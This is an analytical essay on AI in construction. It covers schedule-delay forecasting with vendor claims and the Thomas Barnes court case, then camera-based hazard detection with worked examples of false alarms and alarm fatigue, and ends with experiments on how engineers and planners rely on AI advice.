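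The same document reports that the model identified 47.2 percent of activities that were delayed by more than 50 percent. A delay counted as identified if the model had given it a probability above 30 percent. The company concludes that these delays were preventable, which doesn't follow, since a team can foresee a delay it can't prevent. The company also doesn't report how many activities finished on time after the model had predicted a delay.

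On its current website, nPlan claims that it predicted more than 85 percent of delays longer than a month and that 9 in 10 of its predictions of such delays were correct, which implies that about 1 in 10 was a false alarm. It doesn't state how far ahead it made the predictions. The figures also count each delayed activity separately, although one late activity pushes back everything that depends on it. If the foundations slip by two months and 300 later activities slip with them, one correct prediction about the foundations could count as 301 correct predictions.

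nPlan's *Case Studies* gives results for individual clients. The best known is probably the claim that the American contractor Suffolk raised "activity forecast accuracy" from 48 to 74 percent on a hospital extension in Boston. nPlan's public page on the project describes an 11-storey building of more than 550,000 square feet, but it doesn't define accuracy or give the number of activities. Accuracy could mean finishing within a week of the forecast or within a month of it, and the 26-point gain would mean something different in each case.

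Another case study reports that Network Rail's Great Western Main Line project finished inside the forecast range, though this is weak evidence of accuracy if the range was wide. Network Rail (2020) announced that the software could have saved up to £30 million on the project by flagging risks early, but that saving is hypothetical and depends on how the team would have responded to the warnings. For the Transpennine Route Upgrade, nPlan's *Using AI to de-risk delivery and build trust with passengers* reports 80 risk analyses in six months, work that would have taken one person three and a half years. Faster analysis is useful because it keeps forecasts up to date, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

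Public forecasts of live projects are better evidence because outsiders can check them later. nPlan forecasts that a small nuclear reactor at Darlington, Ontario, will start operating in August 2032, 840 days later than the owner's working plan. Nine intermediate dates have passed, and the company says its forecast was closer than the owner's plan on six of them. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. nPlan also based its forecast on a schedule it rebuilt from public filings, so the result may differ from a forecast based on the owner's actual schedule.

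Vu and colleagues' study is independent of nPlan, though one of its authors works for NCC, the contractor that took part. They built a forecasting model for the Swedish power line, which had about 1,000 tasks. The model used 100 simulated versions of this project instead of data from past projects, and each week it selected the versions that best matched actual progress. They report an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and an average error of 28 days. Both figures can be true because R² measures error relative to how widely the actual times vary. The study's numbers imply a standard deviation of about 166 days, and with a spread that wide, a forecast can be a month out on average and still score 0.92.

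The researchers tested the model only on later stages of the same project. Ottaviani, Ballesteros-Pérez and Narbaev write that a forecasting method has to be accurate, precise and timely on new data as well as in training. A test on a single project can't establish that. The validation results also include no score for the original schedule or the managers' own estimates. Neither this study nor nPlan's 2023 test shows whether the forecast is more accurate than the project manager, which is what she most needs to know when the two disagree.

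### What a schedule does in a contract

A construction contract usually fixes a completion date. If the client causes a delay, the contractor can claim an extension of time, which moves that date, and sometimes money for the extra weeks on site. The two sides then use the schedule to argue about which events delayed completion and which only used up float.

The contract in *Thomas Barnes & Sons Plc v Blackburn with Darwen Borough Council* (2022), a Technology and Construction Court case, used standard British terms that required the contractor to use its best endeavours to prevent delay. Once it became "reasonably apparent" that work was late or likely to be late, the contractor had to notify the client's administrator at once, giving the causes and an estimate of the effect. Under such terms, a manager who dismisses a software forecast of delay takes a risk, because the client may later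 argue that the forecast made the delay apparent. The case did not involve AI and did not settle whether a forecast can have that effect. Liability for delay also depends heavily on the wording of the contract.

### Thomas Barnes v Blackburn with Darwen

Thomas Barnes & Sons agreed to build a bus station in Blackburn in 42 weeks for about £4.5 million. Some steel beams in the office part of the building sagged too much and had to be replaced, which delayed the work. The council was responsible for that delay because its consultant, Capita, had designed the beams. The roof covering was also late, but that was the contractor's fault because it had struggled to find scaffolding and roofing subcontractors. In June 2015 the council terminated the contract with the work unfinished. The contractor's administrators later sued for about £1.8 million, and each side called a delay expert.

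| Source of the date | Completion date |
|---|---|
| Original contract | 19 January 2015 |
| Extensions granted during the work | 13 April 2015 |
| Council's expert | 9 May 2015, or 2 June if the council was to blame for rebuilding a wall |
| Contractor's expert | 8 November 2015 |
| Judge | 10 August 2015 |

The contractor's expert, Mr Hudson, worked backwards from the finished building. The hub's external walls were completed after the roof, so he treated the walls as critical and left the roof out. The judge, Stephen Davies, found that Hudson had formed a view of the causes first and then "reverse-engineered" it into a simple chart. The site records showed that the roof had started 31 days late and taken 26 days longer than planned. Hudson had those records, but his report did not mention either delay.

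The council's expert, Mr Gunton, used a computer model of the schedule and checked it against the records. The contractor complained that Gunton relied too much on the modelling when the case required a close look at actual events. The judge thought this criticism had some merit but found Gunton's analysis much more convincing overall.

The judge disagreed with Gunton on one important point, the cause of the delay before about 9 December 2014. Gunton calculated that the work following the steel repairs had float until then, so only the late roof was delaying completion. The judge was prepared to accept this in theory, but he found that both problems had in fact delayed the job. The interior finishes needed both the repaired steel and a watertight roof, and even if the roof had been on time, they couldn't have started any earlier because the steel wasn't ready.

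That finding gave the contractor 119 extra days, but payment for only 27 of them. Under the legal rule both sides accepted, a contractor can probably get more time when its own delay overlaps with the client's, but it can't recover costs that its own delay would have caused anyway. The contractor ultimately received no money, because the council had been entitled to terminate the contract and finishing the building cost more than the contractor was owed.

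Miller and Wallwork (2022), in *Concurrent Delay*, see the case as part of an emerging trend for courts in Britain and Australia to prefer common sense to complete acceptance of delay experts. The ruling on float fits that description. However, the expert who used computer analysis won most of the argument because he could tie his model to diaries, photographs and progress reports, so the case does not show a general distrust of such analysis. The judge also relied on *Walter Lilly v Mckay*, a 2012 decision in which the same court held that it need not choose between the experts' analyses and must decide for itself, as a matter of fact, what delayed the work.

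A learned forecast would be harder to use this way. According to one of nPlan's case studies, a British electricity network operator used the company's forecasts to cut 50 days from a contractor's delay claim. That may work well in a negotiation. In court, a barrister could ask Gunton why he had linked the roof to the interior finishes, and he could explain that plaster needs a dry building. Nobody can explain each fitted number in a trained model that way. The forecast also estimates how long such work usually takes, but the court has to decide what delayed this particular job.

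Missing records weakened both sides' analysis in *Thomas Barnes*. The contractor claimed 75 days for rebuilding a wall after Capita ordered it to move the wall. Each side blamed the other for the wrong measurements. Hudson had not investigated who was at fault, and Gunton had looked for evidence but found none that settled the question. The contractor had the burden of proof, so the claim failed. Nobody could produce the contractor's first schedule, so both experts measured the delays from a later version that already showed the job finishing six weeks late.

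## Disagreements over site safety

A site manager who receives a safety warning may have only minutes to decide how to respond, while a dispute over a schedule can run for months. The manager usually doesn't know how often the system is wrong.

### How data becomes a warning

In a typical camera system, a trained detector finds the people, helmets and machines in an image. The software then estimates the distances between them and applies a rule, such as raising an alarm when a person comes within three metres of a working excavator. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, points out that someone has to design each rule, train each detector on site images and adjust each limit to the camera's position. Some systems also track body movement and joint angles to warn before a worker reaches a dangerous position, according to PYMNTS's *AI Spots Hard Hat Violations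 Before Supervisors Do*.

Singapore began a trial of one camera system, SafeSite VA, at 14 public-sector worksites in the second half of 2025. The Straits Times' *AI-enabled CCTV trial ongoing at 14 construction sites in Singapore* reports that it flags missing protective equipment, people under suspended loads or close to machinery, work at height without railings, and people in unauthorised areas. Supervisors get an alert on their phones with the time and the camera. The safety manager at one railway site said they now usually respond within 15 seconds, though he thought the system was unlikely to stop an accident already under way.

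Newer systems use a vision-language model, which gives written answers to written questions about an image, such as whether the worker is inside the excavator's swing zone. Developers do not have to write a rule for every hazard, but it is harder to find out why the model raised an alarm.

Wearable sensors can warn the person in danger directly. The Canadian startup SenseHuman AI has put four cameras on a hard hat, which vibrates on the side where its software detects a ledge, a trench or something to trip over. BetaKit's *SenseHuman AI is building an AI-powered hardhat that watches your back* reports that the hat can't yet reliably predict objects falling from above. Equipping every worker is also expensive. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) avoids that expense by analysing ordinary site video at the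 end of the shift. This leaves time to run larger models, but the results come too late to warn anyone on that shift.

Software that gives a task or a day's work a predictive risk score uses past records to identify which conditions tended to precede incidents. Suppose one lifting job in 1,000 led to an incident, strong wind doubled the risk and a new crew tripled it. If the two effects are independent, a new crew lifting in strong wind has a risk of 6 in 1,000. The software warns the manager if the firm has set its limit at 5 in 1,000.

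Such a score reflects only the incidents that people reported, so a site that records every near miss may look more dangerous than one that hides them. The Dutch company Ultimo sells software that searches work orders and shift logs for unreported incidents. A CNBC report, retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI走进工地* (2026), gives an example in which a forklift had damaged a warehouse door and nobody had mentioned it.

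The site manager has information that these systems may lack. A camera may flag a man standing two metres from an excavator when the manager knows that he is the mechanic and has the key in his pocket. It may also flag nothing when she knows that the worker who normally guides the excavator has gone home sick. But the camera still monitors the far corner of the site while she is in a meeting.

### How many alarms are real

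Suppose a detector makes 10,000 observations, and 50 of them contain a real hazard. It catches 95 percent of the hazards and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe scenes. On average, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Safe scene | 497.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the 545 alarms are real because, although the detector rarely flags a safe scene by mistake, there are 199 safe scenes for every hazard.

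A single accuracy figure hides this problem. NYU Tandon's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer* reports that Safety AI, a DroneDeploy tool that checks site images for breaches of US safety rules, is 95 percent accurate. In the example above, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.5 percent accurate. Chen Feng, an academic at NYU, asks how to fix the remaining 5 percent. A buyer should also ask how much of this is missed hazards and how much is false alarms.

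Some models do much worse than the detector in the example. Zhou tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 355 pairs of edited images. Each pair showed the same excavator and worker, with the worker inside the machine's operating zone in one image and clear of it in the other. Qwen labelled 84.5 percent of the dangerous scenes as hazardous, but also about 74 percent of the safe ones. Even when the worker was farthest away, it raised a false alarm about two times in three. InternVL labelled every image as hazardous.

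When Zhou removed the worker from the same scenes, Qwen classified only 11 percent of them as hazardous. Its answers depended mainly on whether a worker and an excavator appeared together, and much less on the distance between them. Both models' internal calculations contained information about that distance, but it had little effect on their answers. Zhou used this information to correct Qwen's answers, which raised the share of safe scenes it correctly identified from 36 to 58 percent without changing the share of hazards it detected.

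On ordinary site photographs, Qwen caught 65 of 70 violations but cleared only 8 of 70 safe scenes. If all 10,000 observations in the example showed a worker and an excavator, those rates would produce about 8,860 alarms, and about 1 in 190 would be for real violations. The manager would learn almost nothing from an alarm, because that is barely higher than the 1 in 200 rate of danger across all scenes. Larger or newer models may do better, and Zhou tested only one type of hazard.

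Error rates can also change from site to site. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to using task-specific detectors, along with the work of retraining them. A manager can estimate the share of alarms that are real by checking 100 of them on her own site. Measuring missed hazards takes much longer, because in the example only about 1 in 3,800 observations that raise no alarm contains a hazard.

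### Whether to check or stop work

The right response to an alarm depends on what it costs to respond and what might happen otherwise. Suppose an uncorrected hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing a £5 million loss. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show the method. The expected loss from ignoring one alarm is:

(47.5 ÷ 545) × 0.01 × £5,000,000 ≈ £4,360

The expected loss therefore justifies a £200 check but not a £20,000 stoppage. If the check finds a real hazard, the expected loss rises to £50,000, and stopping work is worth the cost unless there is a cheaper way to remove the danger.

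Checking all 545 alarms costs £109,000, and stopping work for the real hazards costs another £950,000. Together these measures avoid about £2.4 million in expected losses, assuming every check is correct and every stoppage removes the hazard. Stopping work for every alarm would cost £10.9 million.

A more serious hazard can justify stopping work before anyone checks. If the chance of the £5 million loss is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected cost of ignoring an alarm is about £43,600, which is more than the cost of the stoppage. With the other figures unchanged, the two costs are equal when the chance is about 4.6 percent. Speed matters too, because a ten-minute check would be too slow to protect someone standing under a slipping load.

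This calculation doesn't determine what an employer must do. Nisbet (2026), in *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe*, notes that British employers must by law have systems for managing risk, and ForConstructionPros' *What Artificial Intelligence Means for the Construction Workplace* describes a US duty to monitor worksites and prevent hazardous conditions. The calculation also doesn't account for who bears the risk, since the firm saves £20,000 if the manager carries on, but the crew faces the danger.

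### When people stop answering alarms

If each check takes ten minutes, 545 alarms take about 91 hours. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start to ignore the alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If he checks only one alarm in five, at random, he finds only 19 percent of the hazards, or about ten out of 50, even though the detector still catches 95 percent.

A less sensitive detector could protect the crew better. One that catches 80 percent of hazards and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe scenes would raise about 140 alarms, of which 29 percent would be real. If the supervisor answered them all, he would find 40 of the 50 hazards.

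Safety professionals often warn about alarm fatigue, but measurements of it on building sites are scarce. Waleed Umer, an assistant professor at Northumbria University, told CNBC that too many false alarms can lead workers to ignore warnings. Melvin Keyani, a contractor's safety director, makes a similar point in an article republished by CMAA, the US construction managers' association. He adds that firms often introduce several digital systems at once, each with its own notifications. Neither Umer nor Keyani gives a figure for how many warnings workers ignore.

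Some evidence comes from related settings. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) summarises research by Kim and Wogalter, who found that fixed warning signs in industrial workplaces did not hold people's attention in the long term and recommended changing or enhancing them. Obando (2026) writes in *How AI could reduce struck-bys in road work zones* that road workers may also grow used to the danger itself because cars pass them all day.

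*Augmented Reality Warnings in Roadway Work Zones* (2024), which is closer to construction practice, measured how quickly people pressed a button after a visual warning, alone or combined with sound, vibration or both. The tests took place at a desk, in an outdoor mock work zone, and in virtual reality with and without traffic. Tests like this can help a designer choose between a beep and a vibration, but they can't show whether a worker would still respond after a month of false alarms.

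Suppliers now sell software that filters safety alarms. The British supplier Safety Shield Global says in Plant & Civil Engineer's *Safety Shield Global Launches Nexus* that large projects generate thousands of safety signals and alerts a day, few of which need immediate action. It reports a 95 percent reduction in "safety data noise" in early trial data from a UK infrastructure project.

In the example of 545 alarms, a 95 percent cut would leave about 27. But 47 or 48 of the original alarms were real, so the filter would hide at least 20 real hazards. Safety Shield's alerts may contain a much smaller share of serious dangers, in which case its filter might hide none. To find out, a buyer would need to know how many of the alerts the filter hid were serious.

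### When no alarm sounds

In the example, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a hazard from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,800. This applies only to hazards that the detector was built to find, in areas its cameras cover. At the Singapore railway site, 10 of the 31 cameras had the detection software, and the system does not flag a trench wall that is about to collapse.

Suppose a site has 100 hazards, and the cameras can detect only 50 of them. The manager finds 60 percent of both kinds on her daily walks. If the cameras and the manager miss hazards independently of each other, the results are:

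| | Hazards found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Walks only | 60 |
| Cameras only | 47.5 |
| Walks and cameras | 79 |

The cameras help a lot if she keeps walking the site. If she stops because the screen shows no alerts, the site becomes more dangerous than it was before the firm bought them. This is the automation bias described earlier, and Keyani warns that reliance on automated alerts can weaken supervisors' vigilance. PYMNTS claims that ordinary walkthroughs miss up to 70 percent of brief violations. That would be a reason to add cameras, but it doesn't show that cameras can replace the walks.

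Human review of the software's output is no guarantee either. According to 凤凰网, Umer also warned that if AI produces more information than supervisors can read, they may approve its suggestions in batches without looking at them closely.

### Overriding a warning and overriding an all-clear

If a manager wrongly overrides a warning and continues work, someone could be killed. If she stops work unnecessarily after the software found no hazard, the project loses time and money. She should therefore need stronger evidence to override a warning than to stop work without one.

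She should continue only if a specific fact rules out the hazard, such as the mechanic having the excavator's key. A run of days without an accident is much weaker evidence, as the earlier example showed. A suspicion can be enough to justify stopping. If a real hazard would have a 10 percent chance of causing the £5 million loss, its expected cost is £500,000, so a £20,000 stoppage is worthwhile if she thinks the hazard is more than 4 percent likely to be real. At that threshold, 24 out of 25 stoppages would be for hazards that turned out not to be real.

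A firm's rules about who can stop work affect how many hazards go unaddressed. Suppose a site has 50 hazards of the kind its AI cameras look for, and the cameras catch 95 percent of them while the site manager independently catches 60 percent. If either can stop work, it continues despite about one hazard. If both must agree, it continues despite about 21. Letting either stop work also causes more unnecessary stoppages, and if these become frequent, the crew may stop taking both the cameras and the manager seriously.

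Stopping work can itself be dangerous. A crane operator who stops in the middle of a lift leaves the load hanging, and a road crew that stops halfway through a repair may have to spend longer beside traffic. In those cases the manager has to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of continuing, and it may be safer to finish the current step first.

Commercial pressure usually favours continuing work, because the cost of a stoppage appears in that day's records but nobody can point to the accident it prevented. If a team can measure a danger, such as the movement of a trench wall, it can avoid arguing about it under pressure by agreeing a trigger level before work starts.

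### Whether injuries have fallen

The London company FYLD makes one of the best-known claims about AI and site safety. Workers using its software record short videos about the day's tasks, and AI analyses the videos for risks. FYLD (2025) said that these assessments had helped reduce injuries and incidents by "up to" 48 percent across worksites worldwide in 2024. EconoTimes' *Amey Agrees to Deploy AI Risk Tools Across More Than 2,500 Workers* (2026) notes that the company did not state how many sites it included, what it compared them with or whether anyone independent had checked the result.

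FYLD's chief executive, Shelley Copsey, told CNBC that the 48 percent figure came from the company's case studies. It is a maximum, and the best result in a set of case studies can be high by luck. Suppose 20 sites average ten incidents a year each, and the software has no effect. Each site still has about an 8 percent chance of recording a fall of 48 percent or more from one year to the next, so one or two of the 20 probably will. Firms may also buy safety software after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better anyway. On another promotional page, FYLD gives 20 percent as a typical reduction, which is more useful to a buyer but is still the supplier's own figure.

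FYLD (2026) announced in March that the infrastructure company Amey would introduce FYLD's software to more than 2,500 highway workers. A three-month pilot had covered over 500 jobs, 95 percent of which included AI risk assessments, and 85 percent of users were consistently active. FYLD also reported better preparation and fewer abandoned jobs, but its announcement included no injury figures. Greg Sizemore of Associated Builders and Contractors, a US trade association, told Construction Dive that he advises contractors not to take AI safety products "at face value".

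According to 凤凰网, Umer's main objection is that many studies measure what a model can detect, not whether it prevents harm. He also thinks cameras struggle to capture every danger on a constantly changing site. He advises using AI as an "extra pair of eyes", not a replacement for supervision. Keyani makes a related criticism of firms that judge a system by how many alerts it raises. He would measure how quickly people respond and whether workers' exposure to high-risk conditions stays lower.

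Billy Hare, a professor of construction management at Glasgow Caledonian University, told CNBC that most pilot projects focus on productivity and are often based on the assumption that less exposure to danger means less risk. For example, the software company Bentley Systems says a digital model helped one rail project cut site visits by 50 percent and manual surveys by 70 percent. Hare considers the assumption reasonable but wants evidence that the technology prevents accidents. Fewer visits could also mean fewer people notice a problem.

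Independent research hasn't filled this gap. According to EconoTimes, a 2026 review by Jovin, Pesko and Mucenski of 25 studies on AI-enabled autonomy and robotics in construction classed 68 percent as case work or simulations and only 16 percent as involving robust empirical testing. The reported benefits varied with the setting and included detecting hazards and reducing workers' exposure to them.

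National figures can't settle the question either. In Singapore, a minister said the camera trial had reduced unsafe practices at one site, but did not elaborate. Workplace deaths nationwide fell from 43 in 2024 to 36 in 2025, but that count covers every industry, and the trial involved only 14 sites.

In Britain, 25 construction workers died in accidents in the year to March 2026, down from 35 the year before and below the five-year average of 37, according to Construction Enquirer's *Construction site deaths fall to 25* (2026). The 2026 figure is provisional. If the underlying risk had not changed, a fall at least this large from one year to the next would happen by chance about one time in eight. BDC Magazine's *Construction industry remains the UK’s deadliest with no noticeable HSE improvements* (2026) gives 35 deaths for both 2015 and 2025, so there was little sign of lasting improvement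 before the latest fall.

The gap between 25 and the five-year average is harder to attribute to luck, but AI is only one possible explanation. Hare told CNBC that the total was the lowest on record and might reflect slower economic growth. The official figures don't show which sites used AI or how many hours people worked there.

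## How engineers respond to advice they doubt

A correct forecast or warning helps a project only if someone acts on it. Researchers study when people act on advice by giving them advice of known quality and recording whether they take it. Most participants in these experiments are students or people recruited online. The closest study of construction professionals asked them what they would do but did not observe what they did.

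### Measuring reliance

Many experiments have two rounds. A participant first makes a judgement alone, then sees the advice and makes a final decision. When the answers are choices between options, researchers can calculate an acceptance rate, which Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define using only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's:

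acceptance rate = conflicts in which the person switches to the AI's answer ÷ all conflicts

Suppose an engineer and the software each choose 40 beams and differ on 10 of them. If she switches to the software's beam in 3 of those 10, her acceptance rate is 30 percent. Her final choices match the software's in 33 of the 40 cases, but 30 of those matches are not evidence that she relied on it, because she had chosen the same beam before she saw its advice.

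When the answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A planner who first estimates 100 days, sees a forecast of 140 and settles on 110 has given the forecast a weight of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The planner in the earlier example, who moved from 100 days to 120 because of the permit, gave it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the forecast, and it can't be calculated if her first estimate equals the forecast. It is also unstable when the first estimate and the forecast are close. A planner who sees a forecast of 140 days and moves from 138 to 139 has given it a weight of 0.5, even though she changed her estimate by only one day.

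Neither measure shows whether the person was right to change their estimate. If the foundations take 130 days, the best weight on the advice would have been 0.75, and if they take 105, it would have been 0.125. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to calculate acceptance separately for good and bad advice, so they need to know which advice was good, which is easy in an experiment but rarely possible on a project.

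### Choosing between engine brackets

*Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on engineering advice. All 90 participants had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. Nearly all were students, and five described themselves as working professionals.

Each participant compared 30 pairs of brackets, the metal parts that support a jet engine while people handle it. The designs came from a public competition run by General Electric. Participants could rotate a 3D model of each bracket, see how it deformed under load and compare the two designs on a graph. In the first experiment, 33 people weighed two goals, low mass and low deformation. In the second, 57 other people also had to consider how long each bracket would take to print in metal. A label showed which bracket an optimisation model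 supposedly preferred and included a warning that the model might be wrong. In fact, the researchers had chosen every suggestion in advance, and there was no model.

The researchers sorted all 381 competition designs into layers to decide which bracket was better. The first layer held every design that no other design could beat on one goal without being worse on another. They removed that layer and repeated the process until no designs were left. A bracket counted as better than another if it came from a layer at least four steps earlier, and two brackets from the same layer counted as equivalent. Of the 30 suggestions, 15 pointed to the better bracket, 6 to the worse one, and 9 were random picks between equivalent designs. Excluding the equivalent pairs, the advice was right in 15 of 21 cases, or 71 percent.

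| | Two goals | Three goals | Three goals, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Followed the suggestion when the brackets were equivalent | 78% | 45% | 44% |

These are medians across participants. Nandy and colleagues compare the first row with 71 percent, the rate at which someone who always chose the better bracket would have matched the suggestions. Participants matched the suggestions less often than that, so the researchers conclude that engineers underused the advice, which they interpret as algorithm aversion.

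The figures support a weaker conclusion. Consider a participant who never looks at the suggestions and chooses the better bracket 76 percent of the time. She will match 76 percent of the 15 good suggestions and 24 percent of the 6 bad ones:

(0.76 × 15 + 0.24 × 6) ÷ 21 ≈ 61 percent

That is close to what the participants did. They may have distrusted the advice, or they may have decided for themselves and paid it little attention, as some reported in a survey afterwards. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants didn't give an answer before seeing the suggestion and no group worked without suggestions. For the same reason, the 57 percent is not an acceptance rate as defined above.

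In the first experiment, participants handled bad suggestions better than good ones, rejecting a median of 83 percent of the bad ones and following a median of 73 percent of the good ones. The difference was not statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for some pairs being harder than others, and it disappeared in the second experiment.

Participants probably rejected some of the "good" suggestions because their priorities differed from those of the sorting method. The method treated the goals as equally important, but many participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. They often turned down a suggested bracket that was lighter and quicker to print but deformed more. These rejections counted as errors in the experiment, although an aerospace engineer might well consider them sound practice.

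Participants had a fairly clear idea of how reliable the suggestions were. When asked afterwards how often the model had been right, they gave a median answer of 70 percent in two of the three groups and 60 percent in the group that saw explanations. One of the most accurate participants used a simple rule, choosing a bracket if it had less than half the other's weight and less than twice its deflection, and turned to the suggestion only when the two were too close on the graph to decide.

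That habit may explain the 78 percent in the bottom row of the table. With two goals and no clear winner, people seem to have used an arbitrary suggestion to break the tie. With three goals, they followed it about as often as chance would predict, and many said they decided by ranking the goals. But the third goal may not explain the difference, because the experiments took place in August 2021 and November 2023 with different people and different pairs of brackets.

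In the earlier example, one floor used more steel and the other sagged more. If the tie-breaking is real, an engineer who is unsure what the client wants might take whichever floor the software lists first and believe she has made a technical choice.

### Confidence in the software and in oneself

Trust in software can change as people use it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises experiments by Leah Chong and colleagues in which people designed a truss step by step, aiming for a high ratio of strength to weight. At each step an AI suggested the next change, which the designer could accept or reject. The researchers varied the quality of the suggestions and sometimes changed it partway through without telling the designers.

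Poor suggestions lowered designers' confidence in the AI, but good suggestions did not raise it. Nandy and colleagues add that confidence started high, fell quickly when the AI was right 20 percent of the time and held steady when it was right 80 percent. If the same happens on a project, a supplier whose first version is poor could lose engineers' trust and struggle to regain it with a better one.

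Designers' self-confidence changed less predictably. The quality of the AI's suggestions did not affect it at first, but when the quality changed, self-confidence fell whether the AI had become better or worse. Designers also drew wrong conclusions from feedback on their choices, which left them with the wrong level of confidence in both the AI and themselves.

How confidence affects acceptance is less clear. In a related study with chess positions, bad advice lowered people's confidence in themselves, and they could then start to rely on that advice. In the truss study, by contrast, Nandy and colleagues report that designers with less confidence in themselves and more confidence in the AI were less likely to accept its suggestions. It is odd that people who trusted the AI more would follow it less, and the researchers' two tasks can't show which pattern is typical of engineering.

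Takayanagi and colleagues found a more intuitive pattern in a task far from engineering. They asked 121 people recruited online in Britain to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants first marked their prediction and how sure they were on a single scale from −100 to 100. They then saw an AI prediction, labelled at random as 51 or 80 percent accurate, and gave a final answer.

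When the AI disagreed with them, people who had been sure of their answer switched 23 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people who had been unsure. Their confidence mattered more than the AI's stated accuracy. Confident people accepted 30 percent of conflicting predictions labelled as 80 percent accurate, while unsure people accepted 40 percent of those labelled as 51 percent accurate, barely better than chance.

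Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows a further difference:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident people switched | 28% | 21% |
| Unsure people switched | 41% | 43% |

People who were unsure of their own judgement accepted bad advice about as often as good advice. Confident people accepted good advice slightly more often than bad, but they still rejected most of the correct predictions.

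The study claims that managing people's self-confidence could improve performance by nearly 50 percent. That figure is the relative difference between 28 and 41 percent in the first column, which measures acceptance of good advice, not the quality of final decisions. The study also did not test an intervention. Achieving the gain would require lowering people's confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong, but a system that could tell when its advice was wrong could correct it. If lowering everyone's confidence had the effect the table implies, it would raise acceptance of good advice by 13 percentage points and of bad advice by 22.

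A junior engineer who is unsure may accept a wrong recommendation from software as readily as a right one, but being unsure is a poor reason to accept a beam size.

### Teams

Engineers seldom work alone, and a recommendation that helps one person may disrupt a group. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, gave some teams a deep-learning AI and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The AI improved the results of low-performing teams before the change, but worsened those of high-performing teams both before and after it.

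Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes research in which teams designed truss bridges with or without AI. Teams with AI started ahead of teams without it, but later fell back to the same level or below. The university attributes this to cognitive overload and to misplaced confidence, which gave strong teams an "illusion of success". Teams that started to follow the advice also often stopped exploring their own designs, which Nandy and colleagues identify as another likely cause in the same research.

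A strong team has more to lose by following an AI's suggestion. If the suggestion scores 80, a team whose own best idea would have scored 90 loses 10 points by following it, while a team whose best idea would have scored 60 gains 20. A contractor that tests a design tool on its weakest team could therefore see a real improvement and still be wrong to give the tool to every team.

Other experiments have had better results. A later large-scale experiment, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams*, found that teams coordinated and communicated better when their AI had an appropriate interface. In a drone-design study that Nandy and colleagues cite, individuals produced better designs with AI than without it, whether or not they considered themselves experts. So using AI doesn't always make strong designers' work worse. The outcome seems to depend on the tool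 and how it fits into the work, and the 2021 team study tested only one tool.

### Whether explanations help

Engineers who doubt a suggestion may ask the software for its reasons. In the second bracket experiment, about half of the participants also saw an example of another bracket that the model would supposedly have recommended, along with its mass, deformation and print time. Seeing the example had no detectable effect on whether they followed the suggestion or chose the better bracket. Asked whether the examples had helped to explain the suggestions, 15 participants said yes and 14 said no.

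An example of this kind explains little, because it shows what else the model rates highly but not what is wrong with the rejected bracket. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used written reasons instead. They tested a program that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and proposes changes to the rota. Of the 16 participants, 12 were ward managers or their assistants who regularly planned shifts, so they were closer to practising construction planners than the students were.

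Each participant reviewed two sets of six proposed changes, one with reasons and one without. A typical reason was that moving a nurse would reduce overstaffing. People accepted an average of 4.50 changes with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't record whether the proposals were good, so it can't show whether the reasons helped people choose between them.

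Most participants who engaged with the reasons liked them, and several said the reasons made the advice easier to act on. But eye-tracking glasses showed that when the reasons were on screen, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the advice (about 24 percent instead of 19) and a smaller share on the rota itself (about 64 percent instead of 71). Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people took the reasons as reassurance and checked less themselves. If software suggested moving a crew "to reduce idle time," a construction planner could likewise be reassured and not check the schedule to see whether the next area was ready.

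The same study tested whether planners could use information about uncertainty. Some versions of the forecast had a shaded band around the line, which was wider where the forecast was less certain. Suppose the band runs from 10 to 12 nurses on Monday and from 4 to 10 on Tuesday. Tuesday is less certain because its band is three times as wide. Many participants would have picked Monday as the less certain day, because they looked for the band's highest point rather than its width. A written note on how to read the chart didn't solve the problem.

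On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored about 0.95 at identifying the days that needed action and between 0.28 and 0.50 at identifying the most or least certain days. The uncertainty band also lowered their average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Lower confidence in an uncertain forecast can be sensible, but these participants had often misunderstood which days were uncertain. One experienced planner did know how to use the band, and said they would plan spare staff if uncertainty about absences was high. Schedule risk software also presents finish dates as ranges, so firms would benefit from checking that their managers can read them.

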